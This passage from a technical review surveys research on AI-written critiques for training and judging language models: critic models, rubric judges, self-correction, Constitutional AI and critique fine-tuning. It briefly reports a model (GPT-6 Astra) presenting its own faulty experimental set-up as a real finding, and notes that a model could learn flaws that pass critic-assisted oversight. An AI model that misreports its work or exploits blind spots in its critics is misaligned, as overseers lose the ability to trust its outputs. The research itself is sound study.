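Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to look for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with eight critiques on the screen. Labelers with critiques found about 50 percent more flaws, and they gave lower ratings to summaries written by the model. Unaided labelers found a flaw in 54 percent of those summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while labelers with critiques found a flaw in 78 percent and gave an average of 4.9.

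Labelers might have accepted false complaints, so the study also used planted flaws. Some labelers wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded what was wrong with them. Other labelers found the intended flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent with it. The writers judged 71 percent of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73 percent for unassisted labelers, so the extra criticisms were about as accurate as the rest, although the largest increase was in minor faults. Labelers were also told to read only as much of each long passage as they needed, which probably left more for a critic to catch.

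Larger models were better at critiquing their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. People still wrote helpful critiques considerably more often than the best model did.

#### Did the critique add anything?

To test whether the text of a critique is useful, we can compare refinements written with a critique (conditional refinement) to those written without one (direct refinement). Large models improved their summaries both ways. Conditional refinement did better only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Even then, picking the best of eight direct refinements may have worked better for a similar amount of computation. Some of the apparent benefit of critique may therefore come from giving the model another attempt.

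Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of refinement. They did especially badly when they had to revise every summary according to a critique. Training a small model on its own revisions risks teaching it worse answers.

### Detecting a flaw without describing it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing three abilities on the same scale:

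- **Generation (G):** the average quality of one sampled answer.
- **Discrimination (D):** the quality of the better-looking of two answers, chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each has a flaw.
- **Critique (C):** the quality of the better-looking of two answers, chosen by a person who sees one model-written critique of each and judges how valid and serious it is.

One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats the first of the two samples. Generation scores 50 percent by definition. A perfect judge would score 75 percent, because half the time the first sample is already the better one and counts as a tie, and the other half the second sample wins:

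$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times 1=0.75$$

If D is higher than G, the model can recognise some of its own poor answers. If C is higher than G, its critiques help a person choose. The difference between D and C measures how much of the model's ability to detect flaws doesn't reach the person through its critiques.

Saunders and colleagues found no consistent trend of critique catching up with discrimination as models grew. For summaries, discrimination was better, and the gap stayed about the same. On artificial tasks, discrimination was ahead on logic formulas, but critique was ahead on addition and on a reading test. Critique can do better because the person checks whether each complaint is true, while nobody checks the model's estimate of whether an answer has a flaw.

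The model leaves some flaws undescribed because it detects them through statistical patterns. For instance, it may recognise the style of a labeler whose summaries often have flaws, and correctly predict a flaw without locating it. Similarly, a person can see that a smile looks forced without being able to explain why.

This gap matters when people rely on critiques to decide which answers to reward. If the critic can't describe a certain kind of flaw, labelers will miss it, and training won't discourage it. The model could then learn to write answers that have such flaws but look good even to labelers who read the critiques.

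Another of the study's experiments supports this concern. The largest model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones, and it did better by directly estimating whether a summary had a flaw than by writing critiques and scoring the most convincing one. Writing more critiques helped, but performance seemed to level off below that of the direct estimate. In this task, the written critiques lost information that a simple score would have kept.

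The studies below show how to train better critics and where critics still fail. They don't repeat the three-way measurement above, so they can't show whether the gap has closed in newer models.

### Planting bugs to train a critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code and trained the critic with comparisons instead of imitation. Contractors rated several critiques of the same program, and OpenAI used RLHF on these ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

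Rating a critique is hard without knowing what is wrong with the program, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Critics trained without these planted bugs did much worse, including on naturally occurring mistakes.

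Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on natural errors and more than 80 percent of the time on planted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They tended to write shorter reviews than the model and sometimes didn't know the software library in question.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

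$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more errors but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which value of $\lambda$ would produce the best training data, because they would have had to collect a separate dataset and train a model for each value to find out.

Pairing CriticGPT with a person led to fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than using CriticGPT alone. Contractors received CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, and they often deleted some. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, but they still made more false claims than people working alone.

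#### Answers that someone had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a labeler had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another labeler reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24 percent of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When labelers rechecked answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time.

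The critic was therefore useful for finding bad training data, even outside the subject it had trained on. But the two percentages don't isolate its effect, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a labeler who has just read a complaint may be more likely to agree with it. About three quarters of the flagged answers also had no problem serious enough to change the rating much.

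McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better coding model, but didn't test this by training one. They warned that a critic may remove some human biases while adding consistent biases of its own, which could make training worse.

### When the critic's advice misleads a judge

A critic can also advise another model instead of a person. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two answers using a rubric, a short checklist of yes-or-no questions. Unlike a critique, a rubric states what to check instead of what is wrong, but it can mislead a judge in much the same way.

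The judges had 8 billion parameters and were trained with reinforcement learning on 5,000 preference pairs. Kawabata and Sugawara tested them on hard examples in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. For each example, the judge's starting model wrote five rubrics, and GPT-5 rated their quality. The results cover 300 examples with at least one good rubric and one poor one.

| Rubric | Accuracy, Tülu 3 judge | Accuracy, Qwen3 judge |
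|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Randomly chosen rubrics made little difference to accuracy, and in a separate test most self-written rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in the correct verdict. With a poor rubric, both judges did worse than chance and about 11 points worse than with no rubric. The table probably overstates the benefit a developer could expect from a good rubric, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. A rubric that pointed to the right answer was therefore more likely to count as good.

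Kawabata and Sugawara's solution is to train the judge to reject bad advice. They measure the judge's margin, the log-probability of the correct verdict minus that of the wrong one, without a rubric ($m_0$) and with one ($m_r$). A rubric counts as helpful or misleading under these rules:

$$\text{helpful: } m_r > \max(0, m_0) \qquad\qquad \text{misleading: } m_r < \min(0, m_0)$$

Suppose the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 60 percent without a rubric, so $m_0$ is about 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 70 percent is helpful, and one that lowers it to 45 percent is misleading, because the judge now favours the wrong verdict. A rubric that lowers it to 55 percent is neither, and training leaves it out.

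DPO then trains one model to write rubrics like the helpful ones. The judge learns to label each rubric helpful or misleading before it gives a verdict, and it ignores those it labels misleading. This raised the Tülu 3 judge's average on four judging tests from 55.0 to 58.3 percent and the Qwen3 judge's from 74.7 to 78.5 percent. Adding self-written rubrics alone had moved the averages to 52.8 and 75.6 percent. Language models trained with DPO on the improved judges' preferences also did better than those trained on the ordinary judges' preferences.

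The method doesn't require anyone to label rubrics by hand, but it still needs pairs with known preferences to determine which rubrics help. The Tülu 3 judge averaged 70.4 percent with rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model, far better than with its own. A weak critic can learn to avoid some bad advice, but a stronger critic may give much more useful advice.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

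Checking a judge's verdicts doesn't show that its critiques are sound. There are only two possible verdicts on a pair of answers, so a judge can give a false explanation and still be right half the time by chance. If training rewards only the verdict, it also reinforces false explanations that accompany correct verdicts.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to fix this with a small number of human critiques. They trained judges on 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with a critique written by a person. A separate model, which they call the MetaCritic, learned from those critiques what a good assessment of each pair should mention. It then checked each point in the judge's critique and gave a quality score of

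$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

where $m$ is the number of points the critique gets right, $u$ the number it leaves out and $e$ the number it gets wrong. A critique that gets two points right, omits one and misstates one scores $4/7$, or about 0.57. Mistakes cost more than omissions. The judge earned this score as a bonus only when its verdict was also correct, so it couldn't earn credit for a good explanation of a wrong choice.

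Li, Wang and colleagues measured how often correct verdicts rested on critiques that had little in common with a human one. For judges based on Gemma 3 12B, the rate was 26 percent without the bonus and 17 percent with it. GPT-5.5 compared the main arguments of the critiques, so a judge could have been counted as unreliable for giving a valid reason that the human had not thought of.

The better critiques also helped other models revise answers to math, programming and chat prompts. In another test, the judges served as reward models for 100 steps of reinforcement learning on a small Qwen3 model.

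| Judge | IFEval (instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard v2 (difficult chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Trained with EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The judge trained only on verdicts made the model slightly worse at following instructions, while the EnGRICH judge made it better. This is more direct evidence that a better critic leads to a better model than McAleese and colleagues had. But the EnGRICH judge's verdicts were also more accurate, by about three points on average across seven benchmarks, so the gain may not come from the critiques. Another large model, Qwen3.7-Max, had turned the human critiques into checklists for training the MetaCritic, and may have added knowledge that wasn't in those critiques.

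When Li, Wang and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 and kept the same 60,000 pairs, both the verdicts and the critiques improved. Using SFT to copy human critiques was much less dependable. It raised the Gemma judge's average accuracy by about two points but lowered the smaller Qwen judge's by 1.5 points.

### Self-correction without outside evidence

Critique is hardest when a model reviews its own answer without test results, a reference text or another model to help. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models frequently failed to improve their reasoning this way. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues argued that other researchers had often overstated the benefits by using unrealistic set-ups or unfair comparisons. In some apparent successes, the researchers had told the model whether its first answer was right.

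Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on tasks where they expected a second look to help, and compared each model's first answer with its revised one. The table shows the lowest and highest figures among the five models, as percentages of all questions.

| Task | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | 3.0–32.5% | 0–2.1% |
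| BBEH, open answers (reasoning) | 1.8–14.8% | 0.4–9.6% |
| BBEH, multiple choice (reasoning) | 4.0–15.5% | 2.9–13.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 9.0–15.5% | 6.0–9.3% |

Self-correction worked best on the logic formulas, where it removed about two thirds of the errors on average. The model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula, which is hard, but the critic can check a proposed solution one clause at a time. The critic can therefore gain information that the model didn't use when it first answered.

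On multiple-choice reasoning, two of the five models improved significantly, and two became slightly worse. Stav and colleagues also had language models rate how easy answers were to check in each of BBEH's subtasks. These ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from self-correction.

The balance between corrections and new mistakes also depends on how good the model already is. If it answers correctly with probability $p$, corrects a wrong answer with probability $a$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$, its accuracy changes by

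$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

At 50 percent accuracy, self-correction helps whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. At 90 percent, $a$ has to be more than nine times $b$, because the model starts with nine right answers it could spoil for every wrong one it could correct. This may partly explain why the strongest models in the study gained little on most tasks.

A model's accuracy can also improve after revision even when it judges its own answers very poorly. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11 to 13.5 percent after it revised its answers, but it abandoned right answers worth 8.5 of the original 11 points. When most first answers are wrong, changing them almost at random will make some of them right. Training on such revisions would teach the model little about recognising its own mistakes.

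Revising more often, or for longer, doesn't fix the problem. In Codenames, a word-association game, Haiku changed its clue on about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models become less accurate when self-correction exceeds a certain length.

These results are more favourable than the early ones but don't overturn them. Stav and colleagues chose tasks that suited self-correction and didn't test whether answering afresh with the same computation would have worked as well. They also left out summaries, long-form writing and programming. Developers most want critiques for open-ended work like this because automatic checks can't fully assess it.

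### Models that misjudge their own work

Even a very capable model can miss faults in its own work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

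In an earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra misread its own mistake. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do, even though its own results contained evidence of the faulty set-up.

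A critic may also be biased towards answers like its own, and even a moderate bias could reverse the training preferences. Suppose a human answer deserves one point more than the model's on the Bradley-Terry scale. An unbiased critic would choose the human answer 73 percent of the time. If the model is the critic and gives its own answer a two-point bonus, it would choose the human answer only 27 percent of the time, and training on its verdicts would mostly reinforce its existing habits. Collecting more verdicts from the same critic wouldn't help, because they would have the same bias.

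McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually overrated their own critiques, so in their evaluations nobody rated a critique they had written. A developer can apply the same rule to models by using a critic from another model family, though models trained on each other's answers may share some preferences.

### What to test before the switch

A developer can test a critic on a few hundred answers whose faults are known. Some should contain planted flaws, as in the work of Saunders and McAleese, because the person who planted a flaw knows exactly what a good critique should mention. Others should contain the current model's natural mistakes, which may differ greatly from planted ones. The set also needs answers that have been carefully checked and found correct.

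**Critique accuracy** is the share of faulty answers for which the critic identifies the actual fault. A vague complaint shouldn't count. For the bridge summary, "the dates need checking" is much less useful than "the article gives March", and "the summary is too short" would lead to the wrong revision.

**The false-alarm rate** is the share of correct answers in which the critic reports a fault anyway. Its importance depends on how often the model makes mistakes. If a share $\pi$ of answers is faulty, and the critic finds a share $h$ of the faults and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of the correct answers, the proportion of its complaints that are justified is

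$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a critic flags 80 percent of faulty answers and 20 percent of correct ones. When half the answers are faulty, 80 percent of those it flags are in fact faulty. That share falls to 31 percent when one answer in ten is faulty, and to 8 percent when one in fifty is. A test set of mostly planted flaws would therefore make the critic look far more trustworthy than it would be on a good model's ordinary answers.

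**Gain from revision** shows whether a critique helps the model that will learn from it. The developer should compare revisions made with and without the critique, using the same amount of compute, and count the right answers that revision makes wrong as well as the wrong answers it corrects. As a further control, the developer could give the model a critique of a different answer. If that works just as well, the benefit comes from having a second attempt rather than from the critique's content.

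**Agreement with checked answers** measures how well the critic judges. Known results, test suites or experts can provide the checks. The developer should also read a sample of the critiques behind the correct verdicts, because EnGRICH's results show how often the reasons can be wrong. To detect self-preference, the developer should include some pairs in which experts consider a human answer better than the model's own.

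None of these studies establishes how reliable a critique must be to train on. The harm a mistake does depends on how the developer uses the critique. A person who reviews each comment can delete a false alarm, whereas an automatic reward would penalise the model for a correct answer. Developers also need to repeat the tests during training. As the model improves, a smaller share of its answers will be faulty, so a critic that was reliable when training moved to critique can end up producing mostly false complaints, even if the critic itself hasn't changed.

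## How is AI-written critique used in training, and does it have to come last?

A developer whose critic passes such tests still has to decide when in training to use it. Critique has no loss function of its own, so the timing depends on what kind of training signal developers convert it into. OpenAI planned to introduce critique after comparison, once answers became too hard for people to judge unaided, but several methods use it much earlier.

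### Revising answers before comparing them

The AI company Anthropic put critique before comparison in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. An earlier assistant had learned from human comparisons to give canned refusals, because the people rating its answers had rewarded evasiveness. This time, no one labelled answers as harmful or harmless. The researchers wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and used them as follows:

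1. A model that has already learned to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful output.
2. The model criticises its own answer according to a principle picked at random.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the critique.
4. It repeats the critique and revision, four times in all, with a new principle each time.
5. SFT trains a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

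In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The critique says that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and the revision advises against it.

In the comparison stage, which comes next, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model applies a principle to choose between them. The label is the probability the second model gives each choice, so an uncertain judgement has less influence than a confident one. A preference model learns from about 183,000 of these AI judgements and 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness, then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

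Bai and colleagues say the critique stage mainly serves to reduce exploration and shorten the reinforcement learning that follows, which is the usual argument for SFT. After the critique stage, the model was less harmful than the helpful model that wrote the critiques, but more harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. Reinforcement learning on the AI comparisons then made it less harmful than either of those models.

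However, the critic had already learned from comparisons, because Anthropic had trained the helpful model with RLHF on human preferences. The recipe therefore shows that critique can come before comparison for the model being trained and for the quality being taught (here, harmlessness), but not that a model can write useful critiques without preference training.

The critiques may not have been essential either. When the researchers skipped step 2 and told models to revise their answers directly, small models produced more harmful revisions, but large ones did about as well. The 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first answers. As in Saunders and colleagues' work on summaries, much of the benefit for large models may have come from making a second attempt.

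### Imitating the critique itself

Critique Fine-Tuning (CFT) makes the critique the text that a model learns to write. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, gave a model a question $x$ and an answer $y$ that might be wrong, and trained it to produce GPT-4o's critique $c$. The loss is the SFT loss with a different target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\big]$$

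At test time, the model receives only a question and has to answer it directly, so it must apply what it learned from judging solutions to writing them.

The training set had 50,000 questions, about two thirds of them in mathematics, and GPT-4o judged 56 percent of the answers correct. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The first SFT column gives scores for models trained on existing answers that GPT-4o judged correct, and the second for models trained on answers that GPT-4o wrote.

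| Base model | Before training | SFT, checked answers | SFT, GPT-4o's answers | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

CFT beat the better SFT run by 3.5 to 10.4 points. After 8 GPU hours of CFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.2 on five mathematics tests, close to the 50.9 that a reinforcement learning run on the same base model reached with 1,152 GPU hours.

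#### One problem, 600 critiques

In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) reduced the training set to a single problem, about the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Ten models wrote ten solutions each, and seven stronger models criticised every solution. After filtering, 600 critiques remained.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
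|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 17.5 |
| SFT on 600 correct solutions to the problem | 22.9 | 15.4 |
| SFT on about 41,000 problems | 28.9 | 16.5 |
| RLVR on one problem | 40.2 | 19.0 |
| CFT on one problem | 42.2 | 21.7 |

CFT took about 5 GPU hours on the Qwen model, while RLVR on one problem took more than 120. Variety in the solutions mattered, since the Qwen model's average was only about 38 when one model wrote all 100 of them.

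A model can't learn much new mathematics from one problem, so the critiques probably brought out skills it had acquired in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math models seem unusually easy to improve this way. The paper cites earlier work in which even random or incorrect rewards substantially raised the scores of these models, but not those of Llama or OLMo models. A more careful outside evaluation put the Qwen model at 32.2 before CFT, which would reduce CFT's gain from 15 points to 10. Llama's smaller gain is therefore useful evidence that CFT doesn't work only because of a peculiarity of Qwen.

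In experiments by Wang, Nie and colleagues, learning to write critiques worked best on models that had received little or no post-training, and gave mixed results on models that already reasoned well. If critique belonged at the end of training, a developer would expect the opposite.

### Is it the critique or the teacher?

GPT-4o's critiques are long and full of its own reasoning, so CFT might work because the student copies more text from a strong teacher. Wang, Yue and Chen tested the effect of length by using only critiques about as long as ordinary SFT answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 55.2, against 50.4 for SFT on GPT-4o's answers, so length explains little of the difference.

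The teacher's strength matters more. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the average fell from 57.1 to 52.0, which was still slightly better than SFT on answers by the full GPT-4o. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) also suggests that a stronger teacher helps. After one round of correction, AIME 2024 scores rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent for a model that had learned from its own critiques, and to 40.0 percent for one that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's. AIME has only 30 problems, so the two final scores differ by two problems.

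A critique can also contain a demonstration. In the one-problem study, the teachers were prompted to supply the correct solution whenever they found an error, so the student often learned to write a worked answer as well as a diagnosis. SFT on the same teachers' correct solutions lowered the score, which suggests that the solutions alone didn't produce the gain from critique training. But variety could also explain the difference, since 600 correct solutions to one problem are probably much alike and the critiques responded to a wider range of attempts.

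The accuracy of the critiques seems to matter less than one might expect. Wang, Yue and Chen checked 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found errors in about 20 percent. An example critique printed in the one-problem paper also contains an error. The solution gives the cube root of 2,048 as 12, when it is about 12.7. The critique includes a check of the answer that gives $(1728 \times 4)/256$ as 32 instead of 27, and then calls the solution completely correct. A student may still learn to check each step from critiques in which some of the checks are wrong.

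#### Separating the explanation from the correction

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (October 2026), training models as agents that serve airline and retail customers or buy products in a simulated online shop. The student model first attempted each task. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed every step and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each mistake. Every training method used the same attempts and expert comments, so the methods differed only in the text that the student learned to write.

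The table shows results averaged over four students and both environments. In the last three rows, the mistake stays in the prompt, followed by a message that the action was wrong.

| What the student learned at each mistake | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 42.8% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake removed | 51.2% |
| Corrected action only | 52.5% |
| Critique only | 57.4% |
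| Critique, then corrected action | 59.5% |

Critiques alone beat corrections alone in all eight combinations of student and environment, although the students trained on critiques never practised the corrected actions. The average advantage was 5 points, but it was nearly 18 points for the smallest Nemotron model in the online shop and averaged about 3 points across the other seven combinations.

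The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of explanation from that of extra knowledge, because the expert had information the student lacked, such as reference actions and the criteria for success. A critique can state a rule that a corrected action only follows. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information from the expert, the students' success rate fell by 7.5 points on average, much more than when they replaced a detailed critique prompt with a minimal one. The comparison also doesn't equalise the amount of text, so some of critique's advantage could come from longer targets.

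Gemma 4 31B also improved when it learned from critiques of its own attempts, from 65.1 to 69.4 percent on the customer tasks and from 53.1 to 61.0 percent on the shop tasks. It had the reference actions when it wrote the critiques, so this is weaker evidence for self-critique than if it had written them without that help.

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) includes a control that compares three training sets with the same student answers and corrected answers but different critiques. In the first set, each critique identifies the actual error. In the second, it belongs to an unrelated problem, and in the third, it is a fixed sentence stating that the answer is incorrect. Models trained on the three sets scored between 85.5 and 85.7 on GSM8K, but the model had scored 85.3 before training, so this benchmark was too easy to reveal a difference.

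### Critique as part of a score

Written judgements can also feed into the reward. In one version of Constitutional AI, the judging model reasoned in writing about two answers before choosing one. This made it almost certain of its choices, even when the evidence was weak, and the assistant trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by keeping the probabilities used as training labels between 40 and 60 percent. The resulting assistant seemed slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful than one trained without the written reasoning.

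Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, instead gave the reward model the critique as input. A language model criticised each answer in 5,000 human preference pairs, and the reward model learned to score the answer and critique together. A developer must therefore generate a critique of each new answer to score it, so every reward takes more compute.

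The table averages accuracy over five sets of preference tests. Some of the sets include pairs where the worse answer looks more attractive, so an average can fall below 50 percent.

| Model that became the reward model | Without critiques | With GPT-4 Turbo's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| Command 35B, base | 52.5% | 64.5% |
| Command R 35B, after further training | 68.3% | 66.6% |

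Ye and colleagues estimate that a good critique was worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. The last two rows are the most relevant to timing, because Command R is the same base model after SFT and preference training. Critiques raised the base model's average by 12 points but lowered Command R's by nearly two. Critiques from five other models lowered Command R's average further, to between 59 and 64 percent. The critiques apparently interfered with the way of recognising good answers that Command R had already learned from comparisons.

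That result may not hold for newer critics and reward models. The EnGRICH judges did benefit from better critiques, but they wrote those critiques themselves.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a further step, in which the model that writes an answer also judges it against a rubric, on tasks that no program can check. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge as well as to answer, so its judging improves along with its answers. According to DeepSeek, this made scoring more robust and required only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

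This arrangement needs no separate critique stage. Critique begins with reinforcement learning, after each specialist's SFT and before the final distillation. The arrangement also risks self-preference, but DeepSeek reports no comparison with an independent judge, so the size of that risk is unclear.

### Learning from feedback during reinforcement learning

When a model reads a critique and tries again, its second answer is often better than its first. But users usually want a good first answer and have no critique to offer. Two methods from early 2026 train the model to answer the original prompt as if it had already read the feedback.

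#### Turning the second answer into a lesson for the first

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with critiques from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Their self-distillation method has four steps:

1. The student answers the prompt $x_0$.
2. The critic comments on the answer.
3. The student writes a second answer, $y_1$, with its first answer and the comment in view.
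4. Training changes the probability of $y_1$ as an answer to $x_0$ alone, without the comment.

The reward determines whether that probability goes up or down. For the $i$-th second answer in a group, the advantage is

$$A_i = r_i^{\text{second}} - \bar{r}^{\text{first}}$$

A second answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers were right, a right second answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25.

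Ordinary GRPO would subtract the average reward of the second answers, which removes most of the training signal when the feedback works well. If feedback makes 95 percent of second answers right, then in about two thirds of groups of eight, every second answer will be right. Every advantage in those groups will be zero, so the student will learn nothing from them, even if it still fails without feedback. Comparing with the first answers instead keeps the signal until the student can solve the problem on its own.

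Song and colleagues also tested a simpler method that adds the CFT loss to reinforcement learning, so that the student also learns to predict the critic's comments on its own answers. The table shows first-attempt scores. The first four rows are percentages, and language models scored the two writing tests from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
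|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

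The two-attempt version of GRPO lets the student read the critiques but has no step that transfers what it learns to the first answer. Except on Binary Matrix, it did little better than single-attempt GRPO, and sometimes worse, so just putting critiques in the prompt during training is not enough.

The content of the critiques also mattered. Self-distillation did worse on both the logic puzzles and the mathematics when each critique was replaced with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The gains were largest on puzzles that the student could hardly solve at first. Even in these cold-start conditions, a critique of a failed answer can show what went wrong.

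These results don't establish that critiques are better than other help from the same teacher. The critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the student, and the main comparison didn't include SFT or distillation on the critic's own answers. On LitBench, a method that uses feedback to improve text without changing the model's weights reached 8.25, so training wasn't needed for much of the gain in story writing.

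#### The model as its own teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid generating a second answer. Their method, SDPO, gives the model feedback $f$ on its answer and then recalculates how likely each token of that same answer would have been. The model with feedback acts as the teacher, and the model without it is the student. The advantage of a possible next token $v$ is

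$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In the bridge example, suppose the student gives "May" a probability of 60 percent and "March" 20 percent. After it reads feedback that the article gives March, "May" falls to 2 percent and "March" rises to 95 percent. "May" then has an advantage of about −3.4 and "March" one of about 1.6, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have advantages near zero. This is on-policy distillation with the same model as teacher and student, and it trains the student to make the correct word more likely as well as the wrong one less likely.

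On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9 percent before training, 41.2 after GRPO and 48.8 after SDPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many answers to match GRPO's final score. Ordinary SFT on the teacher's successful answers reached 42.7, so training on the student's own attempts seems important. The teacher can't share the student's current weights, because training eventually diverged when the two were always identical. A teacher frozen at its starting weights did nearly as well as a slowly updated one.

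Little of this feedback was AI-written critique. It consisted mainly of error messages, failed tests and correct solutions that the student had found in other attempts. Hübotter and colleagues measured what each source contributed after 60 training steps:

| Feedback | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| The student's own correct solution | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
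| Both, plus the attempt under review | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO did by the end of its longer run. Showing the teacher the original attempt also made the teacher more likely to repeat it.

A critique could provide a training signal that a correct solution doesn't. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) measured how a teacher's token probabilities changed at the places where an answer went wrong. When the teacher had the reference answer in its prompt, its probabilities did not shift at the errors. When it had a critique of that particular answer, they shifted at the errors and favoured corrections. The analysis subtracted the effect of a critique written for a different answer, to check that the critique had to match the answer. The pattern held for two sizes of Olmo 3 reasoning model and for a small Qwen3 model. These measurements of the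 training signal don't by themselves show how much a student would improve.

#### How much depends on model size?

SDPO requires a model that can use feedback to identify its mistakes. It beat GRPO by a wide margin with larger Qwen3 models, but only slightly with the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Mixing the two signals, with 90 percent of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8B one.

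An outside critic can make up for a small model's limits. In Zeng and colleagues' customer service tasks, the smallest Gemma student gained 10.7 points more from critiques and corrections than from corrections with the mistakes removed, while the largest gained 2.7 points more. Song and colleagues used only one size of student, so their results don't show at what size learning from an outside critic's text would start to fail.

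#### What the added feedback contributes

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) also trains on a model's first answers together with revisions that it writes after a critique. Its ablation adds one change at a time to ordinary GRPO, and the final average is 47.1 percent:

- Removing the KL penalty added 1.5 points.
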